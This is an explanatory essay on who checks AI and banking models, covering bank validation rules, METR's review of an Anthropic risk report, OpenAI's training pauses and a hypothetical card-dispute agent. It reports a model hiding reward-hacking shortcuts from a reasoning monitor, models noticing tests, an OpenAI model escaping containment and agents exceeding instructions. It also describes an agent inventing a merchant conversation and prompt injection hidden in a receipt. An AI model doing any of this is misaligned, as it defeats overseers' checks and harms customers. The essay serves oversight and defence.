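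One partial remedy is to build tests from real work, as OpenAI does with its programming sessions, because a copy of an ordinary task contains fewer clues that it is a test. Another is to keep monitoring the model after release, when there is no test to recognise. A third is to check the reasoning that a model writes before it acts for mentions of being tested or plans to cheat.

### When a measure becomes a target

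Written reasoning helps a monitor only if it reflects what the model does. In October 2026 Google described how easily training can make it unreliable. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that during one training run Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, such as cheating on a coding test, to the model's written reasoning.

With the penalty, the shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied entirely on the written reasoning would have missed these unmentioned shortcuts.

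This could happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, and here it penalised writing about a shortcut, whether or not the model took one. Leaving the shortcut out of its writing was often an easier way for the model to avoid the penalty than doing the work honestly. The figures come from one accident, but OpenAI researchers had found the same effect in a deliberate experiment in 2025.

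Economists call this problem Goodhart's law. A measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. If a bank paid its developers a bonus for every validation report with no findings, some would build better models and others would hide the faults. Google does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and cited the accident as an example of why. A laboratory that sees a model plan to cheat can still correct the behaviour by fixing the test or the reward, but if it punishes the model for admitting the plan, it may get no warning next time.

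If developers retrain a model until it passes a whole set of safety tests, the final result may show only that it has learned those tests. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and never using them in training.

### How METR reviewed Anthropic's argument

A published review of one of Anthropic's risk reports illustrates how these arguments work in practice. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development (R&D). Some frontier researchers fear that a model able to do AI research alone could improve AI so quickly that people lose control of it, and that automated research in other sciences could make weapons easier to build. Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

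METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic treated models' ability to do AI research as an early sign of what they could do in other fields, because AI research is the field it understands best. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers. Most of Anthropic's tests of independent work were saturated, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 staff members.

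The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%, so choosing it did not show that a respondent thought the chance was very low.

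Five people at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more doubtful on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although 15 had only put the chance below 50% and one had never directly answered the question.

METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but noted that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could bias the result. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the company's decision, and asked them about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that people can judge such questions well in any case. In its own 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

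Two of METR's objections would apply even to a perfect survey. First, a model that doesn't replace researchers might still speed up their work enormously, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. This could produce much of the danger that Anthropic was trying to rule out. Google's later assessment of Gemini 4 Argon comes closer to what METR wanted, since Google considered the overall speed of AI research as well as full automation. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research overall, although models were automating parts of it.

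The second objection was that Anthropic had given no explicit argument for treating AI research as an early sign of danger in other fields. METR thought AI research probably was an early sign, but a model could in principle become dangerous in biology first.

METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion if it had seen only the original evidence. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested the model itself and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance", along with better early signs of progress, such as how much computing power new methods save.

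Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed sensitive passages, but did neither. METR published two versions of the review in May. One assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the missing answer and add the word "modest" to its description of the question, which removed two of METR's criticisms but not its main one. In August Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, though according to the security blog's commentary it was noticeably less sure, because its best task-based tests were now saturated. METR reviewed that section too, in November.

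METR's agreement offers limited reassurance about the next model because of its timing. METR began its official review on 6 March, about a month after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and based some of its confidence on what had happened since the release. Anthropic could not have used that evidence when it decided to release Opus 4.6, and it will not have such evidence when it decides whether to release the next model. If a model could cause a catastrophe, relying on months of public use to discover this would be dangerous.

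## Who can stop a system, and what are they rewarded for?

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that effective challenge depends on critics' incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are stronger when critics work apart from the developers and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Competence means the technical skill to analyse the model. Critics also need influence, because a correct criticism may change nothing without it, and influence comes from explicit authority, stature within the organisation and support from senior managers.

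SR 26-2 keeps most of this under other names. The Federal Reserve now looks for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the "organizational standing and influence" to bring about change. The guidance still mentions conflicts of interest between developers and validators, but drops the advice about pay and culture. It also ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review, not to how the bank organises its risk staff. That may be true of a single review, but rigour is harder to keep up if the reviewer's boss earns a bonus from the model.

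The table applies these conditions to a typical member of each group. Individual companies differ a good deal.

| | Bank validator | Responsible-AI reviewer | Frontier researcher in a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to | The risk function | Often the legal, policy or product department | Managers at the company building the model |
| Pay | Salary and bonus | Salary, often with company shares | Salary, often with a large holding of shares |
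| Source of status | Rank within the bank | Trust of product teams and executives | Published research |
| Power to refuse | Can withhold approval, but senior managers may overrule | Usually advises | Usually advises |

### Bank validators and their boards

Validators come closest to meeting all the conditions. EU law requires banks to pay control staff independently of the results of the business they check. Without such a rule, a validator's bonus could depend on card profits, and limiting the scorecard to applicants with a credit history would then reduce that bonus.

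Validators' expertise may also be gaining status. Neupane and Sharma, of the analytics firm Crisil Integral IQ, argue that machine learning has reversed the "pecking order" between developers and validators. Modern tools make a model easier to build, but it has become harder to work out when it will fail. Their firm advises banks on such problems, so it benefits if banks accept this argument.

Validators' route to the board varies. In AlixPartners' *2026 European Chief Risk Officer Survey* (2026), 60% of chief risk officers were responsible for model risk, compared with 95% for operational risk. Risk.net's *Enterprise Risk*, a study of the teams that oversee all of a bank's risks, found formal vetoes mainly at the largest lenders, which used them only as a last resort. A rarely used veto can still work, because developers may fix a fault to avoid it.

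A model that the bank already relies on is harder to stop. *Model Risk*, Risk.net's study of 44 banks, reports that many banks have no documented plan for the failure of their most important models. A validator who wants to switch one off may have no replacement to offer.

Risk.net's *The loneliness of the model risk manager*, from 2026, describes validators who have formal authority but little support. Boards know what they are supposed to think about model risk, but their attention drifts when nothing looks broken. Even serious warnings rarely lead to urgent action until a regulator steps in. At some firms, managers who dislike a model's answer pressure the model risk team until the result looks better.

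This account relies on anonymous conversations with people who have reason to feel undervalued, and it does not show how many banks behave this way. Some of them praised Barclays and JPMorgan. Barclays' chief executive, CS Venkatakrishnan, used to be its chief risk officer, so a career in risk can lead to the top. By contrast, a former model risk head at a large US bank said that a bank that dislikes challenge picks a chief risk officer from the business side who "understands us".

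If validators get much of their influence from regulators, they have good reason to defend the rules. In April 2025 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, called for the repeal of SR 11-7. It argued that outdated oversight was slowing the use of AI against fraud and other risks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulatory Reform Gets Closer Ties to Banking Innovation* (2025). By November it had won over some Republican lawmakers, according to Central Banking's *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*. But senior model risk executives at its member banks disagreed because they wanted consistent supervision.

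Both sides had something to gain. Executives would save time and money, while validators owed part of their budgets and standing to SR 11-7. The complaint about wasted effort had some merit. Banks in the 44-bank study said lower-risk models got too much review, while validation teams had to take on more AI work without more resources.

When regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 in April 2026, one model risk executive told Risk.net that "nobody knows what to do" (*Hopes, fears and ‘mass confusion’*). Banks welcomed the freedom to concentrate on the models that matter most. But validators could once warn the lending department that an examiner would object to a departure from SR 11-7. Departing from SR 26-2 doesn't by itself bring criticism, so validators now have to rely more on persuasion.

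### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a model review group, a chief risk officer and nine months' experience with SR 11-7 when it approved the model behind one of the best-known trading losses in banking. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

The Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. Its London traders ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, which work rather like insurance against companies defaulting. In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling risky holdings, but Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading, planned to get $7bn of a $13bn reduction from changes to models and only $2bn from shrinking the portfolio.

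One change was a new value-at-risk (VaR) model. Patrick Hagan, an analyst who worked with the traders, built it in about two months. He had never designed a VaR model before and felt "rushed".

The traders thought the old model exaggerated their risk, and they had some evidence. At its 95% confidence level, losses should have exceeded VaR on about one day in 20, but Hagan said this had not happened once in the previous year. With an accurate model, the chance of 250 independent days without such a loss is about one in 370,000 (0.95²⁵⁰). But the 2011 guidance had warned that people who use a model are less likely to question a result that gives them an advantage.

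On 16 January 2012, the office exceeded its $95m VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its $125m limit. The bank's breach lasted four days. The bank raised its own limit to $140m rather than order the traders to sell. The increase was to last until the end of the month, when the bank expected the new model to be ready. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, each replied "I approve" to the request for the increase. Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

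JPMorgan's reviewers found mathematical and operational problems in the new model. They asked for repair plans but set no deadlines, and the developers never finished the repairs. The bank normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months, but it approved this one on 30 January and applied it to figures from 27 January. The office's VaR fell overnight from $132m to $66m, and the Senate investigators found no sign that the reviewers had asked why. Someone had recommended cutting the office's limit to $70m to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95m, which gave the traders room to take more risk.

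The new figure was also wrong. Hagan had no money for a proper database and entered data into spreadsheets by hand. The bank's own inquiry, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, described staff copying and pasting from one spreadsheet to another. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values instead of their average, which halved the measured movement and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. If a rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1%, the spreadsheet gave 0.1 / 2.1, or 4.8%, instead of 0.1 / 1.05, or 9.5%.

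By the end of March, the portfolio had grown from $51bn to $157bn in face value. Another risk measure had shown in February a possible loss of $6.3bn over a year, but staff in the office dismissed it as "garbage". The bank withdrew the new VaR model on 10 May. By the end of the year, the portfolio had lost at least $6.2bn.

The reviewers were competent enough to find serious faults in the model, but they lacked the influence, or perhaps the will, to delay it until someone fixed them. The OCC told the Senate investigators that a slower approval would have forced the traders to reduce their risk. That may be too hopeful, because the traders' office broke its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012, and managers mostly ignored the breaches or raised the limits. The OCC also received copies of emails about the new model in January and asked no questions.

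### Responsible-AI reviewers and persuasion

A product manager usually has a launch date, and a responsible-AI reviewer who asks for two more weeks of testing puts that date at risk. If the extra tests prevent discrimination, the benefit doesn't appear in the quarterly results because the harm never happened. Few laws require the company to get the reviewer's approval, so the reviewer has to persuade the manager or someone more senior.

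Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners for a 2021 study. Many said that their companies acted mainly after bad publicity or other outside pressure, and that staff often did the work on top of their official jobs. In 2023 Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues called such workers "ethics entrepreneurs", because they had to win support for their ideas inside technology companies. Launch schedules and numerical targets made this harder, as did frequent reorganisations, which broke up relationships that workers had spent months building with product teams. Some workers also feared for their careers if they objected too often. These studies can't show how common the problem is, since people with complaints may be more willing to give interviews.

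Several companies have cut or broken up their responsible-AI teams. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics group in November 2022. Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020, shrank to seven in a 2022 reorganisation, and closed in March 2023. Meta split up its responsible-AI team later that year, moving most of the staff to generative AI. In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other product risks.

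A smaller team doesn't always have less influence. Microsoft kept a central Office of Responsible AI, and a reviewer who moves into a product group may hear about problems sooner, but may then report to the manager whose launch is at stake. Microsoft's reviewers have had some success. In 2022, after a review under its responsible-AI standard, the company withdrew features that claimed to infer emotions from people's faces.

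Researchers in this field can also gain status by publishing, but their employers may dislike the results. Timnit Gebru, who helped measure the errors of face-analysis software, left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who reports to the highest level of management. The employer may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. Responsible-AI reviewers usually have no such protection.

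### Frontier researchers who own part of the company

Frontier researchers usually have the expertise to challenge a model, often as much as the people who built it. It is harder for them to be independent, partly because laboratories pay staff in shares. Suppose a researcher holds $2m of shares and thinks a three-month delay would cut the company's value by 3%. By that estimate, persuading the company to delay would cost the researcher $60,000. A disaster might cause far greater losses, but mostly to other people.

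In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it did not have enough support among the staff to make the decision last. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Many who signed were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86bn, though they may also have trusted Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly.

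The fear of losing shares can also keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they didn't promise in writing not to criticise the company. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the threat. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now protects staff who report certain severe risks.

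Belief in the mission can counter financial incentives, since someone who joined a laboratory to prevent a catastrophe may report a fault even if doing so lowers the share price. But staff can also use the mission to justify carrying on, if they think a less careful company would take the lead whenever theirs slowed down. This argument needs evidence that the rival is less careful and would not slow down too. Staff at several laboratories believe one another's laboratories are less careful than their own, so some of them must be wrong.

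A researcher who loses an argument can resign publicly. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable systems, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This can draw attention from journalists and lawmakers, but a researcher can do it only once, and the company loses a critic who knew its systems well.

Publication gives frontier researchers a stronger reason to look for faults than most validators have. A researcher who shows that a famous model cheats may become well known and get job offers, while a validator's best finding goes into a confidential report. But surprising misbehaviour is easier to publish than a careful test that found nothing, so published work may make misbehaviour look more common than it is. A laboratory can also hold back research on its own models.

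Researchers at METR and the UK's AI Security Institute are not paid in shares of the companies they check. But they depend on those companies for early access to models, and neither organisation can forbid a release.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI has shown that a laboratory will sometimes stop training its models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company announced the halt within hours of disclosing several incidents from the summer, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Some found keys giving access to Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Others posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet.

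TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives a different cause for the pause. OpenAI's incident report links it to the escape of 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the filtering meant to keep it off the internet. The emergency stop also failed, and OpenAI took two and a half hours to end the run. Permission to stop a system is of little use if the switch does not work. OpenAI has since built a central control that can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

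OpenAI paused without an order from any regulator, and President Trump said that week that the US would not be "putting on brakes". Under OpenAI's procedures, its leaders made the decision, and they also chose when to restart. The company promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and later said the pause had lasted from 20 September to 1 October.

This was OpenAI's second halt in three months. During the August halt, the company also moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). Each halt put OpenAI at risk of falling behind its rivals. According to Condon, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, which suggests each would find it easier to slow down if the other did too.

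The pauses are good evidence that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. They are weaker evidence that a safety researcher can stop a model, because both followed embarrassing incidents and lawmakers were already pressing the industry to slow down. The September pause lasted 11 days and covered training and evaluation, so it may not have interrupted sales of existing products. A researcher's private warning just before a profitable launch would be a harder test.

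### When checking becomes a ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that even a reviewer with every formal power may produce little of value. He was writing mainly about Britain, where formal checks had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities.

The argument begins with outsiders who want to know whether a school teaches well. Good teaching is hard to observe, so auditors check things that leave a record, such as whether the school has a teaching policy and reviews it every year. The school may set up an office to produce these records while teachers carry on as before, or teachers may change their lessons to suit the audit. Either way, the audit reassures people enough that they stop asking questions. If something then goes badly wrong, they tend to blame that particular audit and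 ask for more auditing rather than doubt auditing itself.

A check can reassure people without giving them much evidence that a model is sound. Suppose 10% of models have a serious fault, and a check passes 95% of sound models and 90% of faulty ones. A pass then lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9.5%, although everyone may feel much safer. If the check passed only 20% of faulty models, a pass would lower the chance to 2.3%, but the signed report might look the same.

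Some bank validation fits Power's description. *Beyond mirror validation*, a paper summarised in Risk.net's *Model risk* section, examines validators who rebuild a developer's model, confirm that it gives the same numbers and check that it ranks borrowers well. They can do all this correctly and still miss that changing conditions have made its estimates of default too low. In the London Whale case, by contrast, the reviewers learned about serious faults, but an empty repair plan let the bank approve the model as if someone would fix them.

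New York City's law on hiring software shows how the same thing can happen to a responsible-AI practice. Since 2023, employers that use certain automated tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates between groups, but the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders could not tell which.

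Frontier laboratories describe the tests they ran on a new model in a document called a system card, which can appear too late to inform decisions about using the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card for it about three weeks later. Google called the early version experimental and may well have tested it properly beforehand, but the card could not help anyone decide whether to start using the model when it came out. METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey raises a similar worry about risk reports. Other laboratory tests have changed how a model was released. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because, after testing, it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

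Power's critics can reply that routine makes scrutiny dependable. If reviews happen only when someone is suspicious, they depend on that person's courage and free time. When reviews are routine, a junior validator can begin one without accusing anyone. More than 90% of respondents to RMA's survey formally review their riskiest models every year, even when the models seem to be working well. Half also validate those models, which is deeper work, every two years.

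Evidence from medicine supports both views. When eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to a study published in 2009. Five years later, a study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had adopted checklists under government pressure, found no significant fall. The studies differed in other ways, and Ontario's death rate was already low, but staff can complete even a useful checklist without having the conversation it was meant to start.

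Following its normal practice might have helped JPMorgan more than extra courage would have. The bank would have shown the old and new VaR figures side by side for several months, with one twice as large as the other, and its staff would have had much longer to ask why.

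## Who is responsible for checking a frontier model used inside a bank?

A US bank is responsible for every system it uses, even if another company built it. But no federal guidance settles which staff should check a frontier model or what a proper check would involve. Banks have answered these questions differently, and so have regulators in other countries.

### The exclusion in SR 26-2

In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They say a bank should use its own risk management and governance practices to determine which controls these tools need. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models, such as those that score credit applicants.

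Guidance on conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and effective challenge covers the three-number credit scorecard but not a language model used to communicate with the same customers. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* supports removing a framework that fits language models badly, but warns of a danger in doing so without a replacement. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, another opinion article in American Banker, cautions banks that the footnote "is not a reprieve".

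That warning is fair because examiners can still act if a badly controlled AI tool breaks the law or leads to unsafe practices. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that by June, regulators had begun asking about AI in routine bank examinations.

When the agencies issued SR 26-2 in April, the OCC promised a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. Regulators often use such requests to gather views before writing new guidance. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note from the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it since.

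State officials want to move faster. In September, the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners can use for AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, though most of the largest have national charters and answer to the OCC. Some attorneys general want Congress to reverse the federal agencies' approach to AI agents (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

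### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November the OCC bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for the agency's examiners to use in judging how banks use AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". The framework has sixteen components in six pillars.

| Pillar | What an examiner might ask about an agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | What may it do? |
| Risk | How bad would a wrong answer or action be? |
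| Control | What would prevent an unauthorised or unsafe action? |
| Oversight | Who monitors it, and who is accountable for its use? |
| Resilience | Can the bank contain a failure, recover and keep working? |
| Assurance | What evidence is there that the controls still work? |

The OCC suggests that banks rank their uses of AI by the possible consequences, how much agency the system has and how closely people oversee it, more than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. But most rules-based software would not count as a model under SR 26-2.

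Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other factors that a bank may consider, including the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse a decision. These factors go beyond SR 26-2's purely financial definition of model risk and are closer to what a responsible-AI reviewer looks for.

Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, for example, they would treat the error as a compliance or operational problem that AI caused or worsened. This keeps each problem with the people who understand it. But if one faulty agent causes small problems in several departments, nobody might notice that they share a cause. SR 26-2 recommends assessing model risk in aggregate, though the OCC was careful not to imply that banks must do the same for AI.

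The OCC commits to very little on validation. According to Morrison Foerster, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for AI, but banks may adapt how often they check a system, how widely, and how independent the checkers are. The OCC gives sensible reasons for this flexibility, including that AI systems can answer the same question differently each time and that vendors keep updating their products. It also suggests monitoring for rare events that could cause material harm as well as average performance, which a frontier researcher would welcome.

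The framework creates no new expectations for banks, and most of its suggestions use "may" or "could". Banks do not have to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). They would still be unwise to ignore it, because it gives their examiners a list of questions. American Banker points out that regulators also issued SR 11-7 as guidance, but the Government Accountability Office concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act.

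Under the framework, a bank may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. It can decide whether model risk, technology, compliance or a new team checks the AI.

### Britain and Singapore

The Bank of England defines a model more broadly than US regulators do. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, covers qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so a system that writes text can count as a model. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Each of these banks should give one senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management, so a supervisor knows whom to question when something goes wrong.

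In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines specifically for AI, including generative AI and agents, at all financial institutions. Each institution would list its uses of AI and rate each one by its possible impact, complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. The last factor resembles the OCC's concern with delegated agency.

An international bank could therefore find that model risk guidance excludes its AI assistant in New York but may cover the same assistant in London, while Singapore's regulator wants it on a separate list of AI systems. Applying the strictest treatment everywhere would probably be simplest, but it would slow down the New York office, where competitors may be doing less.

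### A model, software or a service?

Michael Hsu, who led the OCC as Acting Comptroller from May 2021 to February 2025, thinks banks make a "category error" if they assume generative AI is close enough to something they already know how to manage. Hsu's essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) uses the example of ChatGPT, which calculates outputs from inputs, as a model does, and carries out tasks, as software does. Banks also buy it as a service from another company.

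In a bank, validators usually check models, the technology department tests software, and a third team vets vendors. If a bank sends ChatGPT only to the validators, they may study its answers carefully without asking what it can do through its access to other systems, or what happens if the vendor withdraws it.

Using all three processes might not be enough either, because generative AI has properties that none of them was designed for. Users can instruct it in ordinary language, which makes it easier for attackers to misuse. Its answers are very hard to explain, and it may do things that nobody programmed it to do.

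Hsu's warning draws on two banking crises. Before 2008, investors, banks and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low-risk, from ordinary corporate debt to complicated securities built from risky mortgages. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the usual categories for deposits drew too little attention to uninsured depositors, who then rushed to withdraw their money. These cases are good evidence that bad categories can hide serious risks, but they do not show that calling a chatbot a model would be as serious an error.

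A bank can fit AI into its existing processes, combine the relevant parts of those processes for each use, or build a new framework just for AI. Hsu thinks it is too early to say which is best, but believes that banks may soon be taking a bigger risk by adopting AI too slowly than too quickly.

Hsu also argues that banks cannot apply standard validation techniques to generative AI and need evaluations instead. The essay compares validation and evaluation to baseball and golf, which both involve hitting a ball with a stick but require different skills.

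Validating the credit scorecard and evaluating a frontier model take different skills. A validator can work out from the scorecard's three numbers how it will score any applicant, and can later count how many borrowers defaulted. Nobody can work out how a frontier model will behave by reading its billions of numbers, so an evaluator has to set it tasks and grade the answers. The results apply only to tasks like those in the test.

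Hsu goes too far in ruling out validation techniques altogether. If a bank uses a frontier model only to decide whether customers should get refunds, a validator can compare the model's decisions with those of experienced staff, much as they would benchmark any other model. The validator still couldn't judge from the model's design whether it would handle an unfamiliar case well.

### Banks that validate generative AI anyway

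Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader at Citi, proposes that banks use their existing process to classify both the generative system and the applications built on it as models, and to validate them before deployment (*Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, Risk.net, 2026).

Sharma accepts that foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath these applications, are hard to validate in the traditional sense. The purpose of validating them would be to make sure someone identifies and manages their particular risks, such as invented facts. Sharma based the recommendation on tests but kept the results confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether validation found faults that other checks would have missed.

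Before regulators withdrew SR 11-7, at least two large banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, were already validating generative AI by default, including assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. Most banks avoided validating Copilot by classifying it as a productivity tool, because they saw validation as an obstacle and were afraid of falling behind. The head of AI at one large global bank thinks Copilot should not go through validation, and told Risk.net that "you cannot validate a foundation model."

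The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a bank can check whether Copilot summarises loan files accurately even though it cannot check everything an employee might ask. A bigger issue is who would check Copilot if the bank did not classify it as a model. A model risk unit already has independent staff, an inventory and the power to withhold approval, while a new AI committee may have none of these. But a validation report based on a few hundred questions could easily make people trust Copilot too much for uses the report did not cover.

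Besides validation, Sharma proposes a library of approved prompts and review by a person, and considers human review the most important control against invented facts. Approved prompts might work for employees who ask for the same summary every week, but a bank can't control what customers write in their complaints.

Risk.net predicts that regulators will come to expect all banks to follow the practice of the more careful ones, as they did with SR 11-7. The OCC has not done so yet. Its November framework lets each bank decide whether to validate Copilot.

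### An agent that settles card disputes

Suppose a bank uses a vendor's frontier model as an agent that settles card disputes. When a customer reports a charge they don't recognise, or goods that never arrived, the agent reads the complaint and the merchant's evidence and decides whether to refund the money. The bank gets 2,000 disputes each working day, or about 500,000 a year. Before it had the agent, 40 employees settled 50 disputes a day each. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

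US law requires a bank to investigate a credit card dispute reasonably before rejecting it, to explain any rejection, and to finish within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is shorter. The bank has the same duties whether an employee or an AI agent makes the decision. Before launching the agent, the bank should have evidence for at least five claims.

| Claim | Who can test it | A useful test | What the vendor's safety documents may offer |
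|---|---|---|---|
| The agent decides disputes correctly | Bank validator | Compare its decisions with experts' on past disputes | Scores on general tasks |
| It treats customers fairly | Responsible-AI reviewer | Change a complaint's wording but not its facts | Bias tests on standard questions |
| Outsiders cannot manipulate it | The bank's security team | Hide instructions in a receipt | Results of the vendor's own attacks |
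| It does not deceive the bank or exceed its permissions | The vendor, outside evaluators and, in part, the bank | Compare its records with the bank's own logs | Conduct tests in other settings |
| The bank can recover if it fails | Card operations staff | Switch it off and settle disputes by hand | Very little |

**Accuracy.** If the agent agreed with the experts on 970 of 1,000 past disputes, and the experts were right, it would make about 15,000 wrong decisions a year. The average could also hide a weakness. The agent might get 891 of 900 simple cases right (99%) but only 79 of 100 difficult ones, such as arguments over whether a sofa matched its description.

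After launch, the bank can also learn from appeals, but these reveal only some mistakes. Customers who wrongly receive a refund are unlikely to complain, and some who are wrongly refused one will not appeal.

The agent may treat customers unfairly by responding to how well they write. To test this, the reviewer could take 500 complaints in fluent English and rewrite each one as someone still learning the language might, without changing the facts. Suppose the agent refunds 400 of the originals and 370 of the rewritten versions, with 40 decisions switching to a refusal and 10 switching to a refund. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a lopsided result, but the reviewer should also run the same complaints twice to see how often the agent changes its decision when the wording stays the same.

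This test is cleaner than comparing groups of real customers, whose disputes may differ in many ways. But it covers only the differences the reviewer thinks to test, and customers may be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to language.

A dishonest merchant could manipulate the agent by uploading a receipt that includes, in letters too faint for a person to notice, an instruction to reject the customer's claim. The agent might follow the instruction because it receives its own instructions and the merchant's evidence as the same kind of text. Hsu calls this indirect prompt injection and recommends red-teaming to find such weaknesses.

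The bank can't test every possible trick, so it should also limit the damage a successful one could do. For example, it could prevent the agent from sending money anywhere except the customer's own card, and require a person to approve refunds above $500. These limits work even if the model has been fooled, as long as separate software enforces them.

Suppose the agent must contact the merchant before refusing a claim, but the merchant doesn't reply. The agent might record a conversation that never took place so that it can close the case. This makes adversarial model risk a practical problem, because the bank would normally use the agent's records to check its work.

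A frontier laboratory can study this kind of behaviour much better than a bank can, because it has access to the model's internal numbers and full written reasoning, while customers often get only a summary of that reasoning. But the bank has its own email and telephone logs, which the laboratory lacks, and can use them to automatically check every conversation the agent reports. This would catch an invented conversation, though not a false account of a real one.

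**Recovery.** If the bank keeps only 10 of its 40 employees, they can settle 500 disputes a day by hand. If the agent were down for ten working days, 20,000 disputes would arrive and 15,000 would remain unsettled, with the legal deadlines still running. The bank also needs to know which version of the agent made each decision, so that it can find and correct the wrong ones.

Having a person approve every decision would reduce several of these risks. If each approval took five minutes, 2,000 a day would take about 167 hours, or 21 full-time employees, which is more than half of the original team. Those employees would find the agent right about 97 times in 100, and might start approving its decisions without reading them properly. The OCC distinguishes this arrangement from one in which people monitor a system and can step in. The bank might sensibly require approval for large or unusual disputes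 and have people monitor the rest.

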